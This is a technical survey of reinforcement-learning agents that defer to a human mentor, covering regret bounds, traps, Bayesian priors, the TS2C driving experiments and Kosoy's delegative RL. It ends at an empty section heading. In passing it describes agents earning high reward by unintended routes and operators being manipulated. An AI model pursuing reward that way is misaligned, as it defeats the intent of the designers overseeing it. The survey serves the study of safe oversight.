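# AI agents that defer to a human when expected reward falls: performance guarantees and their assumptions

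## What deferral is and how a guarantee against the human is stated

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, chooses actions one after another and receives a number, the reward, after each. An agent that can defer may also, at any step, let someone else choose the action. This is usually a human, but a program that people already trust can also fill the role. The one who chooses is called an advisor, a teacher, an expert or, in most work since 2020, a mentor. A handful of such agents have been proven, under stated assumptions, to end up doing about as well as their mentors or better. In some designs, the agent also avoids harms that the mentor would avoid.

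*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the examples of a self-driving car with a person on board who can take the wheel and an AI doctor working under a human one. In the car, either the computer or the person is steering at any moment. Suppose the maker claims that the car drives at least as well as the person. This could mean that over a year its journeys are as quick and smooth, on average, as the person's would have been. It could mean that at any given moment, leaving the computer in charge offers as good a future as handing over the wheel. Or it could mean that the car never does the kind of thing the person would never do, such as driving on the pavement to get round a queue. A car can pass one of these tests and fail another, since driving on the pavement may well improve its average journey time.

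### Policies, rewards and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, normally between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action for any history. The mentor also has a policy, even if nobody could write it down. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for any history and action. The true environment is $\mu$.

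These definitions are very permissive. For example, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent correctly labels the current step number "prime" or "composite". No situation recurs in this environment, so an agent can't do well merely by remembering what worked last time.

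To compare policies one needs a single number for the future. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses by coming later: a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then, in the form that Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use,

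$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all random outcomes. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the value so that a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much an agent weighs later rewards against immediate ones, which can determine whether it prefers a safe policy or a risky one. Suppose careful driving earns 0.9 at every step, while reckless driving earns 1 at every step but carries a 1% risk after each step of a crash that ends all reward. The careful policy has value 0.9 whatever $\gamma$ is. The reckless policy has value $(1-\gamma)/(1-0.99\gamma)$, which is about 0.50 for $\gamma = 0.99$ but 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.5$. A short-sighted agent therefore prefers to drive recklessly, and learning better would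 not change that. Theorists describe how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the discounted weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all but 1% of the weight falls within the next 459 steps.

A deferral rule is the condition, checked at each step, under which the agent hands control to the human mentor. Under some rules, the agent estimates the value of continuing by itself and defers when that estimate is too low compared with either a fixed threshold or what the mentor might achieve. Other rules depend on the agent's uncertainty. The agent may defer because the situation is unlike any it has encountered, or because it cannot tell whether the action it is considering is safe. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the probability of deferring rises with how much the agent expects to learn.

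### Regret

Value looks forward from one moment. Regret adds up the shortfall over a whole run. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define the regret of a policy over $T$ steps as

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

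that is, the most reward any policy could expect to collect, minus what this one expects to collect. There is no discounting in it. The policy on the left of the minus sign is the comparator, and a guarantee against a human comes from putting the human there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, do this: their regret is the mentor's expected total minus the agent's, with both starting from the same state. Regret of this kind can go below zero, because the agent may beat a mediocre mentor.

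*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the agent with the best possible policy, even though the agent can ask an advisor. An agent that hands every decision to a safe but mediocre advisor therefore fails by this measure.

No learner can have zero regret from the start, since it has to find things out. It can aim for sublinear regret, meaning that $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step, $R_T/T$, goes to zero. In the standard example, a learner chooses among $K$ slot machines with unknown payouts. Leike and colleagues quote a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for this problem, which no algorithm can improve on. With ten machines, ignoring constants, the loss is 100 after 1,000 plays and 1,000 after 100,000 plays, so the average falls from 0.1 per play to 0.01.

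This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a car, because a regret of 1,000 over 100,000 steps could mean 1,000 separate accidents if each one reduces reward by one unit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell similarly object that the usual standard lets an agent keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less frequent. They instead require the total probability of a catastrophe over the whole run to approach the mentor's.

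### Traps

Some mistakes lose the agent far more than one unit of reward. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can still obtain, and Kosoy's paper opens with a nearly minimal example. The agent starts in state $s_1$ and has two actions, $a$ and $b$. As long as it keeps taking $a$, it receives a reward of 1 each time. If it ever takes $b$, it moves permanently to state $s_2$, where every action gives a reward of 0. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

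The agent has no data before its first move, so that move cannot depend on which of the two environments it is in. Let $p$ be the probability that it begins with $b$. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss is then about $pT$ in the original environment and about $(1-p)T$ in the twin. These losses add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more, which means that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Randomizing or computing more does not change this sum. Waiting for more data does not help either, because the agent gets data only by moving, and its first move may be fatal.

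Most theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming, for example, that the environment has none or that somebody resets the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Leike and colleagues note that traps make worst-case regret linear in general environments. They obtain sublinear regret by assuming recoverability, meaning that even after following the worst policy for a long time, an agent that switches to the best one gets back nearly all the value. This is reasonable for a game program, but not for a car that can drive off a bridge. Another approach is to compare the agent with a policy that starts from the agent's current state, so that earlier mistakes don't count against it. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent already in a trap then counts as acting optimally, because no policy could do better from there.

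Kosoy changes the problem by giving the agent a special action that lets an advisor choose for it. The advisor's choice affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees what the advisor chose. In the two-state example, one such request is enough if the advisor always avoids traps. When the advisor picks $a$, the agent learns which environment it is in and can continue alone, having lost nothing. Kosoy expects this to work outside toy examples because, for any task people can already do, somebody has the necessary knowledge, though much of it may be too intuitive to write down as a formal rule.

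### What the agent knows beforehand

Several of these agents are Bayesian. Such an agent starts with a list of environments it considers possible, finite or countably infinite, and gives each environment $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w_\nu$. It predicts with the weighted average of them all, the mixture

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu .$$

After each step, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Environments that predicted badly gradually lose their weight. To act, the agent can choose the policy with the highest value under $\xi$.

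In Kosoy's pair of environments, this does not help by itself. With weight $w$ on the original and $1-w$ on the twin, starting with $a$ has value $w$ and starting with $b$ has value $1-w$. At equal weights, the agent has no reason to prefer either action. At $w = 0.9$ it plays $a$, which is optimal in the original environment but immediately fatal in the twin.

The mixture does limit how long the agent can go on being wrong about what it observes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) sets out the argument for pure prediction. The mixture $\xi$ contains the true environment with weight $w_\mu$, so it assigns every sequence of observations at least $w_\mu$ times the sequence's true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, however long the sequence. This also bounds the expected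 sum of the prediction errors over all steps, given a suitable measure of distance between the two forecasts. A prior weight of one in a thousand gives a bound of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8. Many of the theorems about deferring agents include $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ because it bounds the total prediction error that comes from not knowing the environment at the start.

The allowance covers only predictions about what follows from the actions the agent takes. If the car never turns left at a certain junction, its record may contain nothing about that road, and a wrong belief about it can last forever. Leike and colleagues describe how a bad enough prior can keep a Bayesian agent on a poor policy in this way, as long as the policy brings in some reward. A mentor who turns left at the junction supplies the missing evidence.

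The argument also works only if $w_\mu$ is above zero, which means the true environment must be on the agent's list. This assumption is called realizability. If the true environment is missing, $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell count realizability as one of two awkward requirements of the Bayesian approach, along with being able to compute the updated weights at least roughly. The weights are easy to compute for a short finite list of environments, but it is hard to believe that such a list includes the true one.

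Theorists who want to make realizability believable include every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A thousand 9s take a thousand digits to write out, but, in Rathmanner and Hutter's example, the words "one thousand 9s in a row" describe them completely. A typical random number of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. Changing the computer shifts $K$ by no more than the length of a translating program. The universal prior gives environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of description halves the weight, and no computable environment gets zero. The bound on total prediction error over the agent's lifetime becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, about 693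 if the true environment $\mu$ takes 1,000 bits to describe. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, so theorems about an agent built on it describe an ideal with unlimited computing power.

### Three promises

Cohen and Hutter's introduction lists three results for one agent, which make a useful checklist for the field. First, the value of the agent's policy comes to at least match the mentor's. Second, the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Third, the agent never causes an unprecedented event, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, so any such event first happens while the mentor is choosing. An unprecedented event is one of a suitably simple kind that has not yet occurred in the agent's history.

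Each of these is easy to achieve alone. An agent that defers at every step matches the mentor's reward and avoids whatever the mentor avoids, but it saves the mentor no work. An agent that never defers has a query rate (the share of steps on which it defers) of zero, but it guarantees nothing else. An agent that parks permanently at the roadside may well avoid everything the mentor would avoid while collecting almost no reward.

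Matching the mentor's reward also differs from avoiding what the mentor would avoid because rewards are imperfect measures of what people want. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, start from the concern that a capable agent can earn high reward by a novel route its designers never intended. Such an agent would satisfy any regret bound. The guarantee about unprecedented events covers this case without requiring anyone to list the dangers in advance, but it stops protecting against a particular event once the mentor has caused that event, even by accident. Cohen and colleagues prove that their proposed agent, Mentee, matches its mentor in the limit and asks for help less and less often. Mentee relies for its safety on leaving exploration to the mentor.

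An agent can ask for help less and less often without ever stopping. If it defers at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its query rate approaches zero, but it has asked 1,000 times by step one million and will ask again about 2,000 steps later. A human therefore has to remain available to answer.

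## When the human's value is known: the basic guarantee and a driving experiment

Suppose an agent knows, for every situation, how much reward its mentor would go on to collect, and how much the mentor would collect if the agent first took one action of its own. This agent can avoid traps without exploring, and the proof that it does at least as well as its mentor takes a few lines. No real agent knows this much, and designs for realistic agents differ mainly in what they use in place of this knowledge.

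### The rule

In the simplest setting, the agent sees a state $s$ that contains everything relevant to the future, like the position on a chessboard. Papers in this setting usually define value without the factor $1-\gamma$, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Let $V^h(s)$ be the value of letting the mentor act from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q^h(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the mentor act from the next step onwards. The agent takes action $a$ if

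$$Q^h(s,a) \ge V^h(s)$$

and otherwise defers for one step.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cautious mentor who never overtakes. Following the lorry earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. On the open road the mentor earns 1 per step, or 10 in total. Overtaking earns 0.5 during the manoeuvre and then leads either to the open road or to a crash that ends all reward. The car is now in a bend, where overtaking succeeds 40% of the time. At the next step it will reach a long straight, where overtaking succeeds 90% of the time.

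In the bend, overtaking is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 4.1$, which is less than 5, so the agent defers. On the straight, it is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.6$, so the agent overtakes. Starting from the bend, the two drivers together achieve $0.5 + 0.9 \times 8.6 = 8.24$, compared with 5 for the mentor alone. However, they crash one time in ten, while the mentor never crashes. The rule keeps the expected reward from falling below the mentor's, but it allows any risk that the reward makes worthwhile.

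### The proof

The difference $A^h(s,a) = Q^h(s,a) - V^h(s)$ is the advantage of action $a$: what the agent gains or loses by taking it once before the mentor resumes. The performance-difference lemma states that the gap between any policy $\pi$ and the mentor is the discounted sum of these advantages along the path that $\pi$ takes:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^h(s_0) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^h(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

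*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which uses a version for tasks of fixed length, credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. The usual proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out, rests on a cancellation. Taking $a_t$ and then letting the mentor act brings in $r_t$ now and $V^h(s_{t+1})$ one step later. The expected advantage at step $t$ is therefore the expectation of

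$$r_t + \gamma V^h(s_{t+1}) - V^h(s_t).$$

We multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps. The rewards add up to the value of $\pi$. The term $\gamma^{t+1}V^h(s_{t+1})$ appears with a plus sign at step $t$ and a minus sign at step $t+1$, so it cancels. The only $V^h$ terms left are $-V^h(s_0)$ and one at the far end, which shrinks to zero because rewards are bounded.

Now let $\pi$ be the combined policy. When the agent defers, the expected advantage is zero, because $V^h$ is the average of $Q^h$ over the mentor's own choices. When the agent acts, the advantage is zero or more, because the rule requires it. The sum cannot be negative, so the combined policy does at least as well as the mentor from every starting state. In the lorry example, the advantages are 0 in the bend and 3.6 on the straight one step later. Discounting the second gives 3.24, the gap between 8.24 and 5.

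Traps do not harm the agent in this setting. In Kosoy's two-state environment, the fatal action has $Q^h = 0$, while a mentor who avoids it has $V^h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent never takes that action. The impossibility argument for that environment does not apply because the agent knows these values before its first move.

The rule can still miss good plans. For example, a shortcut might require two turns the mentor would never make. After the first turn the mentor would drive back, so that turn looks like a loss with no gain, and the agent never makes it. Comparing whole policies avoids this. In *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (2023), the agent switches to another policy when that policy's value is at least as high as its current one's. The paper proves that the agent loses nothing from the switch onwards if it then stays with the new policy.

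### When the estimates are wrong

A real agent has only estimates $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$. Suppose each is within $e$ of the truth, and the agent acts whenever $\hat Q(s,a) \ge \hat V(s)$. Then

$$Q^h(s,a) \ge \hat Q(s,a) - e \ge \hat V(s) - e \ge V^h(s) - 2e.$$

Each action the agent takes by itself therefore has an advantage of at least $-2e$. By the lemma, the total loss against the mentor is at most

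$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 2e = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, this is 10 out of a possible 100, so the agent may lose a tenth of the possible value even though its estimates are accurate to one part in 2,000 of their range.

The loss can be this large. Suppose the mentor earns 1 at every step, and the agent has an action that earns 0.9 and changes nothing else. The true values are $V^h = 100$ and $Q^h = 0.9 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.9$. If the agent underestimates $V^h$ by 0.05 and overestimates $Q^h$ by 0.05, both estimates are 99.95, and it acts. It makes the same choice at every later step and collects 90 instead of 100. Each decision seems to lose little because $Q^h$ is calculated as if the mentor takes over at the next step, which never happens.

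If $e$ is known, the original guarantee holds again if the agent acts only when $\hat Q$ exceeds $\hat V$ by at least $2e$, because the true advantage of acting is then never negative. However, the agent also defers on some actions that would have gained up to $4e$.

The weak point is the assumption that no error exceeds $e$ in any state the combined policy reaches, for any action the agent considers. Testing the estimates on recordings of the mentor's driving gives an average error over situations the mentor gets into, but the agent leaves those situations as soon as it does something the mentor would not do.

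The problem gets worse when the agent chooses among many actions. Suppose that it knows the mentor's value exactly and considers a hundred actions, each truly worth 0.5 less than deferring. If its errors about the actions' values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, any single action looks at least as good as deferring only 0.6% of the time. The best-looking of the hundred does so 46% of the time, and the best-looking of a thousand does so 99.8% of the time. Because the agent picks the action it overestimates most, a small average error is little assurance that it will defer when it should. The same is true when a learned Bayesian predictor supplies the values.

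### Classifiers that defer

The problem is much easier when the agent makes only one decision. Machine-learning researchers use "learning to defer" for classifiers that either label a case or pass it to a person, such as a program that reads X-rays and sends some of them to a doctor. With a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, $Q^h$ is the probability that the program's label is right, and $V^h$ is the probability that the doctor's would be. There is no later reward, so $\gamma = 0$, and the rule is to label the X-ray if the program is at least as likely to be right as the doctor.

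Suppose half the images are sharp and half are blurred. The program is right on 90% of the sharp images and 60% of the blurred ones, while the doctor is right on 85% of the sharp images and 80% of the blurred ones. Alone, the program is right on 75% of all the images and the doctor on 82.5%. If the program takes the sharp images and the doctor takes the blurred ones, together they are right on 85%.

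With $\gamma = 0$, the loss from wrong estimates is at most $2e$, so an error of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. A mislabelled X-ray also doesn't affect which image comes next. The program's makers can ask doctors to label a large set of images and measure how often the doctors are right on each kind. To make the corresponding measurement for a car, someone would have to try each doubtful manoeuvre and then let the mentor drive on from there.

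### Counting the episodes in which a student does worse

An agent that starts without knowing the environment can have a performance guarantee relative to its teacher if it can start over after every mistake. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison studied a student that runs repeated episodes, each from a start state. Before an episode, the teacher may demonstrate the task from that state. The student sees all the rewards and can find a better policy than the teacher's.

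The basic guarantee builds on a measure from the year before, which counts the episodes in which the student's value from the start state is more than $\varepsilon$ below the teacher's. For suitable classes of environment, with probability $1-\delta$, this count stays within a bound that grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. The teacher can save the student many attempts. For example, a student alone may need $2^n$ attempts to open a combination lock with $n$ binary switches, about a million for 20 switches, but one demonstration reveals the combination.

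Walsh and colleagues also wanted to use few demonstrations. In their protocol, the student announces the value it expects to achieve, and the teacher decides whether to give a demonstration. In the simplest version, the teacher gives one if the announced value is more than $\varepsilon/2$ below its own. Their theorem bounds the number of demonstrations by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the number of pessimistic mistakes, which are errors that make some policy look worse than it is. Between demonstrations, the student can spend only a polynomial number of steps performing more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the teacher.

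The proof considers a student that is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than its teacher. If the student's announced value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, it falls below the teacher's threshold and the teacher gives a demonstration. The student has already picked the best plan according to its own model, so its model must underestimate the value of the teacher's policy by at least $\varepsilon/2$. The demonstration therefore corrects an error in the model with high probability, and the student can make only a limited number of such errors. If the student greatly overestimates its own value, the teacher may not step in, but the student's lower-than-expected results then correct the model.

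In a simulated block-stacking task, the student typically needed one demonstration to learn when each action was possible and then worked out the actions' success rates alone. It received extra demonstrations only twice in 30 trials. In a small hunting game, the teacher knew the best way to shoot a monster but ignored the berries, which were worth 2 points each. The student learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries by itself, so it earned more reward than the teacher.

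Letting an overconfident student fail is acceptable only because the next episode starts afresh. On a real road, the first failure could leave the car in a state it can't recover from.

### TS2C

By 2023 researchers were applying the value comparison to neural networks that steer simulated cars. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, presented a method at the ICLR conference called Teacher-Student Shared Control, or TS2C. A fixed teacher policy $\pi_T$ guards a student policy $\pi_S$ during training. The teacher takes over in state $s$ if

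$$V^{T}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\left[Q^{T}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon,$$

where $V^T$ and $Q^T$ are the teacher's equivalents of $V^h$ and $Q^h$. This is the elementary rule with a tolerance: the student may act even if it loses up to $\varepsilon$ by doing so. The proof uses the performance-difference lemma in the same way as above. Each step under the student's control has an expected advantage of at least $-\varepsilon$, and so the value $J$ from the starting state satisfies

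$$J(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) \ge J(\pi_T) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text multiplies the loss by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the teacher's share of control, weighted by how much the two policies disagree. The proof doesn't support that factor, because the states where the policies disagree most need not be the ones where the student loses most. Even if the factor were simply the share of steps the student controls, it would make little difference, because Xue and colleagues set the thresholds so that the teacher intervened less than 5% of the time.

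Earlier methods let the teacher take over whenever the student's action differed too much from its own. Xue and colleagues object that this limits a good student to the level of a mediocre teacher. In their example, the student wants to overtake a slow vehicle and the teacher prefers to stay behind it. A rule that compares actions would always prevent the student from overtaking. The value rule allows it if the expected return is high enough, and the lemma allows the sum of advantages to be positive.

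They also derive an upper bound on how much the mixed policy can outperform the teacher under the older kind of rule. This bound explains less than the overtaking example. It multiplies the largest possible reward by several factors, one of which is $\sqrt{2}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 14,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. No policy can collect more than 100 times the largest reward at this $\gamma$, so the bound rules out nothing unless the other factors are tiny.

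Xue and colleagues also derive a safety bound for the student's exploration. For each crash or lane departure, they subtract a penalty from the reward, then apply the same theorem to the penalized reward. The resulting limit on crashes includes a term that grows with how much more reward the mixed policy earns than the teacher, so a student that drives faster than its teacher may crash more often without violating the bound.

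### The driving experiments

TS2C has to learn the teacher's values before it can make the comparison. For the first 50,000 steps the teacher drives, with random noise added to its controls so that the data cover more situations. Ten neural networks, each starting from different random weights, then estimate $Q^T$ from the same data. TS2C uses the average of their estimates in the comparison, with $\varepsilon = 1.2$. If the ten estimates for the student's action differ too much, the teacher takes over regardless of the comparison, because the car is probably in a situation that the data do not cover. The student also receives a penalty whenever its behaviour leads to a takeover, which trains it to need less help.

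Most of the experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can generate any number of road layouts. The students trained on 100 scenes, and Xue and colleagues tested them on 50 others. The reward grew with speed and distance, plus 20 points for reaching the destination. They ran each method with four random seeds.

Every teacher was a trained policy. For the main comparison, Xue and colleagues took a strong, a medium and a weak teacher from different stages of one network's training. TS2C's students reached similar scores within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had. Students trained with two older methods stayed near the level of the medium and weak teachers and had more accidents during training. TS2C's students also outperformed teachers that had been trained with a different algorithm or by imitation. In three simulated movement tasks outside driving, TS2C beat an agent that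 learned without a teacher. One of the older methods did better than TS2C on the simplest of these tasks, balancing a pendulum, where the controls have a single dimension and copying the teacher with small corrections is enough.

These results support the value comparison as a training method, but the theorem adds little to them. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows a loss of 120. Human drivers recorded in the same simulator for *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) earned about 378 points per journey over some 500 steps, which is roughly 0.75 per step, or about 75 in total after discounting. If rewards in the TS2C experiments were similar, a car that stood still and earned nothing would satisfy the inequality. The theorem also assumes exact values, and errors of up to $e$ in the networks would add another $2e/(1-\gamma)$ to the permitted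 loss.

Using a program as the teacher removes several difficulties. Its driving stays consistent over time, it tolerates noise on the steering wheel, and it can supply as much data as the value networks require. A different limitation, noted by Xue and colleagues, is that the method needs access to the reward, so it cannot work where nobody can write one down.

### What changed when people took the teacher's place

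Later systems used people as teachers, and their designers had to allow for human error. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) note in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* that even experts get tired or distracted. In their system, the person decides when to take over, but the system then estimates the value of the person's action and that of a standard traffic model's action, and the car carries out the one with the higher estimate.

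With exact values, the lemma guarantees only that this combination does at least as well as the policy whose values the comparison uses. The combination can do better than both the person and the traffic model by choosing state by state, as in the example of the car behind the lorry, and it can do worse than both if the estimates are wrong. Huang and colleagues' theorem that it earns exactly as much as the better of the two therefore cannot be right in general.

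Human attention is limited, even in a simulator. In the experiments in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), people corrected an agent as it drove. Each session lasted less than an hour, and participants had to rest for at least three hours before the next one.

Li and colleagues reduce the burden by letting the person leave once the system has learned a policy from about 15,000 steps of human control. A second policy starts as a copy of the first and is trained to increase reward. At each step, the system estimates the average and spread of the returns from both policies, and uses the second only if these estimates make it likely enough to earn more. However, the spread partly reflects chance events on the road, so a small spread does not prove that the training data included enough similar situations.

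The theorem compares the final system with the policy learned from the human, not with the human. If the learned policy drives worse than the person did, the final system can also do so without violating the theorem. In MetaDrive, the system earned an average return of 393, compared with 378 for the human drivers, and had 0.16 collisions per journey, compared with their 0.39. But it reached its destination on 91% of journeys, compared with 97% for the humans.

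## Delegative reinforcement learning: asking an advisor in order to avoid traps (2017–2019)

The agents described so far either had estimates of the human's value or could start again after a mistake. Between 2017 and 2019, Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on an agent with neither advantage. It gets a single run in an unknown environment that may contain traps. To avoid them, it can ask an advisor to choose an action, which Kosoy calls delegating. One request was enough in the two-state trap example, but with many states the agent must repeatedly decide whether to ask.

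Kosoy's comparator is the optimal policy, so the advisor may fall far short of the standard that the agent has to meet.

### Only the advisor sees the reward

In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent never observes a reward. It has a list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward function and the advisor's behavior. The advisor knows the true environment and reward, so its choices are evidence about both.

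Kosoy sets the discount factor to $\gamma = e^{-1/t}$, so that $t$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, and scales values to lie between 0 and 1. Let $L(a)$ be the loss from action $a$: the value of acting optimally from now on, minus the value of taking $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The advisor may make mistakes, but the probability $P(a)$ of choosing $a$ must satisfy

$$P(a) \le e^{-\beta L(a)} \max_b P(b).$$

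A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable advisor. Kosoy proves that if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$ and the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal policy's goes to zero as $t$ grows.

For a finite list, the agent computes the expected loss of each action under its current beliefs and delegates if none is below $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$. A commenter on the post explained that this threshold balances the loss from acting alone against the loss from delegating. If the agent acts alone for about $t$ steps and loses less than the threshold at each, it loses at most about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$ in total. It loses about $\beta^{-1}$ each time it delegates, because the advisor is imperfect. Each delegation also yields information of order at least $t^{-2/3}$, and the agent has only a fixed amount to learn, so it delegates at most on the order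 of $t^{2/3}$ times. The total loss from delegating is therefore also at most about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$, a bound that vanishes only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

### A three-action example

Kosoy worked through an example in the comments. Action 0 leads to a trap where all later rewards are 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1, and neither has any other effect. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the labels.

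Suppose $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = t^{2/3} = 10{,}000$, at the edge of what the theorem requires. Action 0 loses almost all the value, so the advisor may choose it with probability at most $e^{-10{,}000}$. Action 1 loses only one step's reward, a millionth of the total, so the advisor only has to be $e^{0.01}$ times as likely to choose action 2, or about 1% more likely. Such an advisor chooses action 2 about 50.25% of the time and earns about half the possible reward, and an agent that always delegated to it would earn no more.

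Kosoy's agent instead delegates for a number of rounds of order $t^{2/3}$, sees which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action forever. Ordinary statistics gives the same exponent. Over $n$ rounds, the share of action 2 has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the agent has to detect an edge of order $t^{-1/3}$, so $n$ must grow like $t^{2/3}$. For 95% confidence, the agent needs about 108,000 rounds if $t$ is a million (11%) and about 10.8 million if $t$ is a billion (1.1%).

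Readers objected that such an advisor sometimes falls into the trap, so the agent must have linear regret. Kosoy replied that this would be true of a fixed policy judged over increasingly long runs. In the theorem, both the agent's policy and the advisor's may depend on $t$, and the probability of entering the trap goes to zero as $t$ grows.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it requires a very reliable human. People don't become more careful just because the agent they advise has a longer horizon. If someone makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 requests, a slip is almost certain over 108,000 requests. The figure $e^{-10{,}000}$ is stricter than this example needs, because it comes from the exponential form of Kosoy's condition. But to keep the total risk from slips at 1%, the advisor could still make no more than one fatal slip in about 11 million requests.

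Kosoy also acknowledges that no human knows the true environment. In a variant of the theorem, the advisor acts well given its own beliefs, which may be uncertain, and the agent assumes in its prior that those beliefs are well calibrated. The agent's expected value, calculated with the advisor's beliefs, then approaches the best possible. If the advisor is wrong about a danger, the agent can be wrong too.

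### A merely sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) drops the requirement above that the advisor's most likely action be optimal. It also lets the agent see the reward and restricts the environment to a finite number of states. An advisor is $\epsilon$-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the value still obtainable in the long run, and it takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

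"In the long run" means in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A thousand steps are negligible in that limit, so a blunder that loses a thousand steps of reward is compatible with sanity.

A sane advisor can perform very badly. Suppose one of ten slot machines pays 1 per play and the others pay nothing. An advisor who chooses at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1, because this environment has no traps and the advisor picks the best machine one time in ten. The advisor earns 0.1 per play on average, while the theorem requires the agent's average to approach 1.

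Learning is slower under the weaker assumption. The regret, converted to undiscounted rewards over $n$ steps, is of order $n^{3/4}$, compared with $n^{2/3}$ for the earlier design.

The post also covers corrupt states, in which the advisor or the reward signal has become unreliable, for example because someone has manipulated the operator. The agent treats such a state as inescapable and without reward. This works if the advisor never enters corrupt states and the agent can do nearly as well as possible without entering them. Kosoy called the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans. It also excludes the use Kosoy cared about most, an AI that prevents catastrophes, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

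Michael Cohen, who later proposed Mentee with two colleagues, raised a different objection in the comments. One of the proofs discards every state that can't be reached from the starting state. Cohen argued that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments contain no traps, so the theorem would not address the problem it was meant to solve.

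Kosoy did not answer this comment, but the objection fails. In the two-state trap example, the agent can reach both states from the start, so the proof discards neither. The trap remains, and the proof does not require a way out of it. The ban on lowering long-run value would also be pointless in an ergodic environment, where no single action can lower that value.

### The 2019 algorithm

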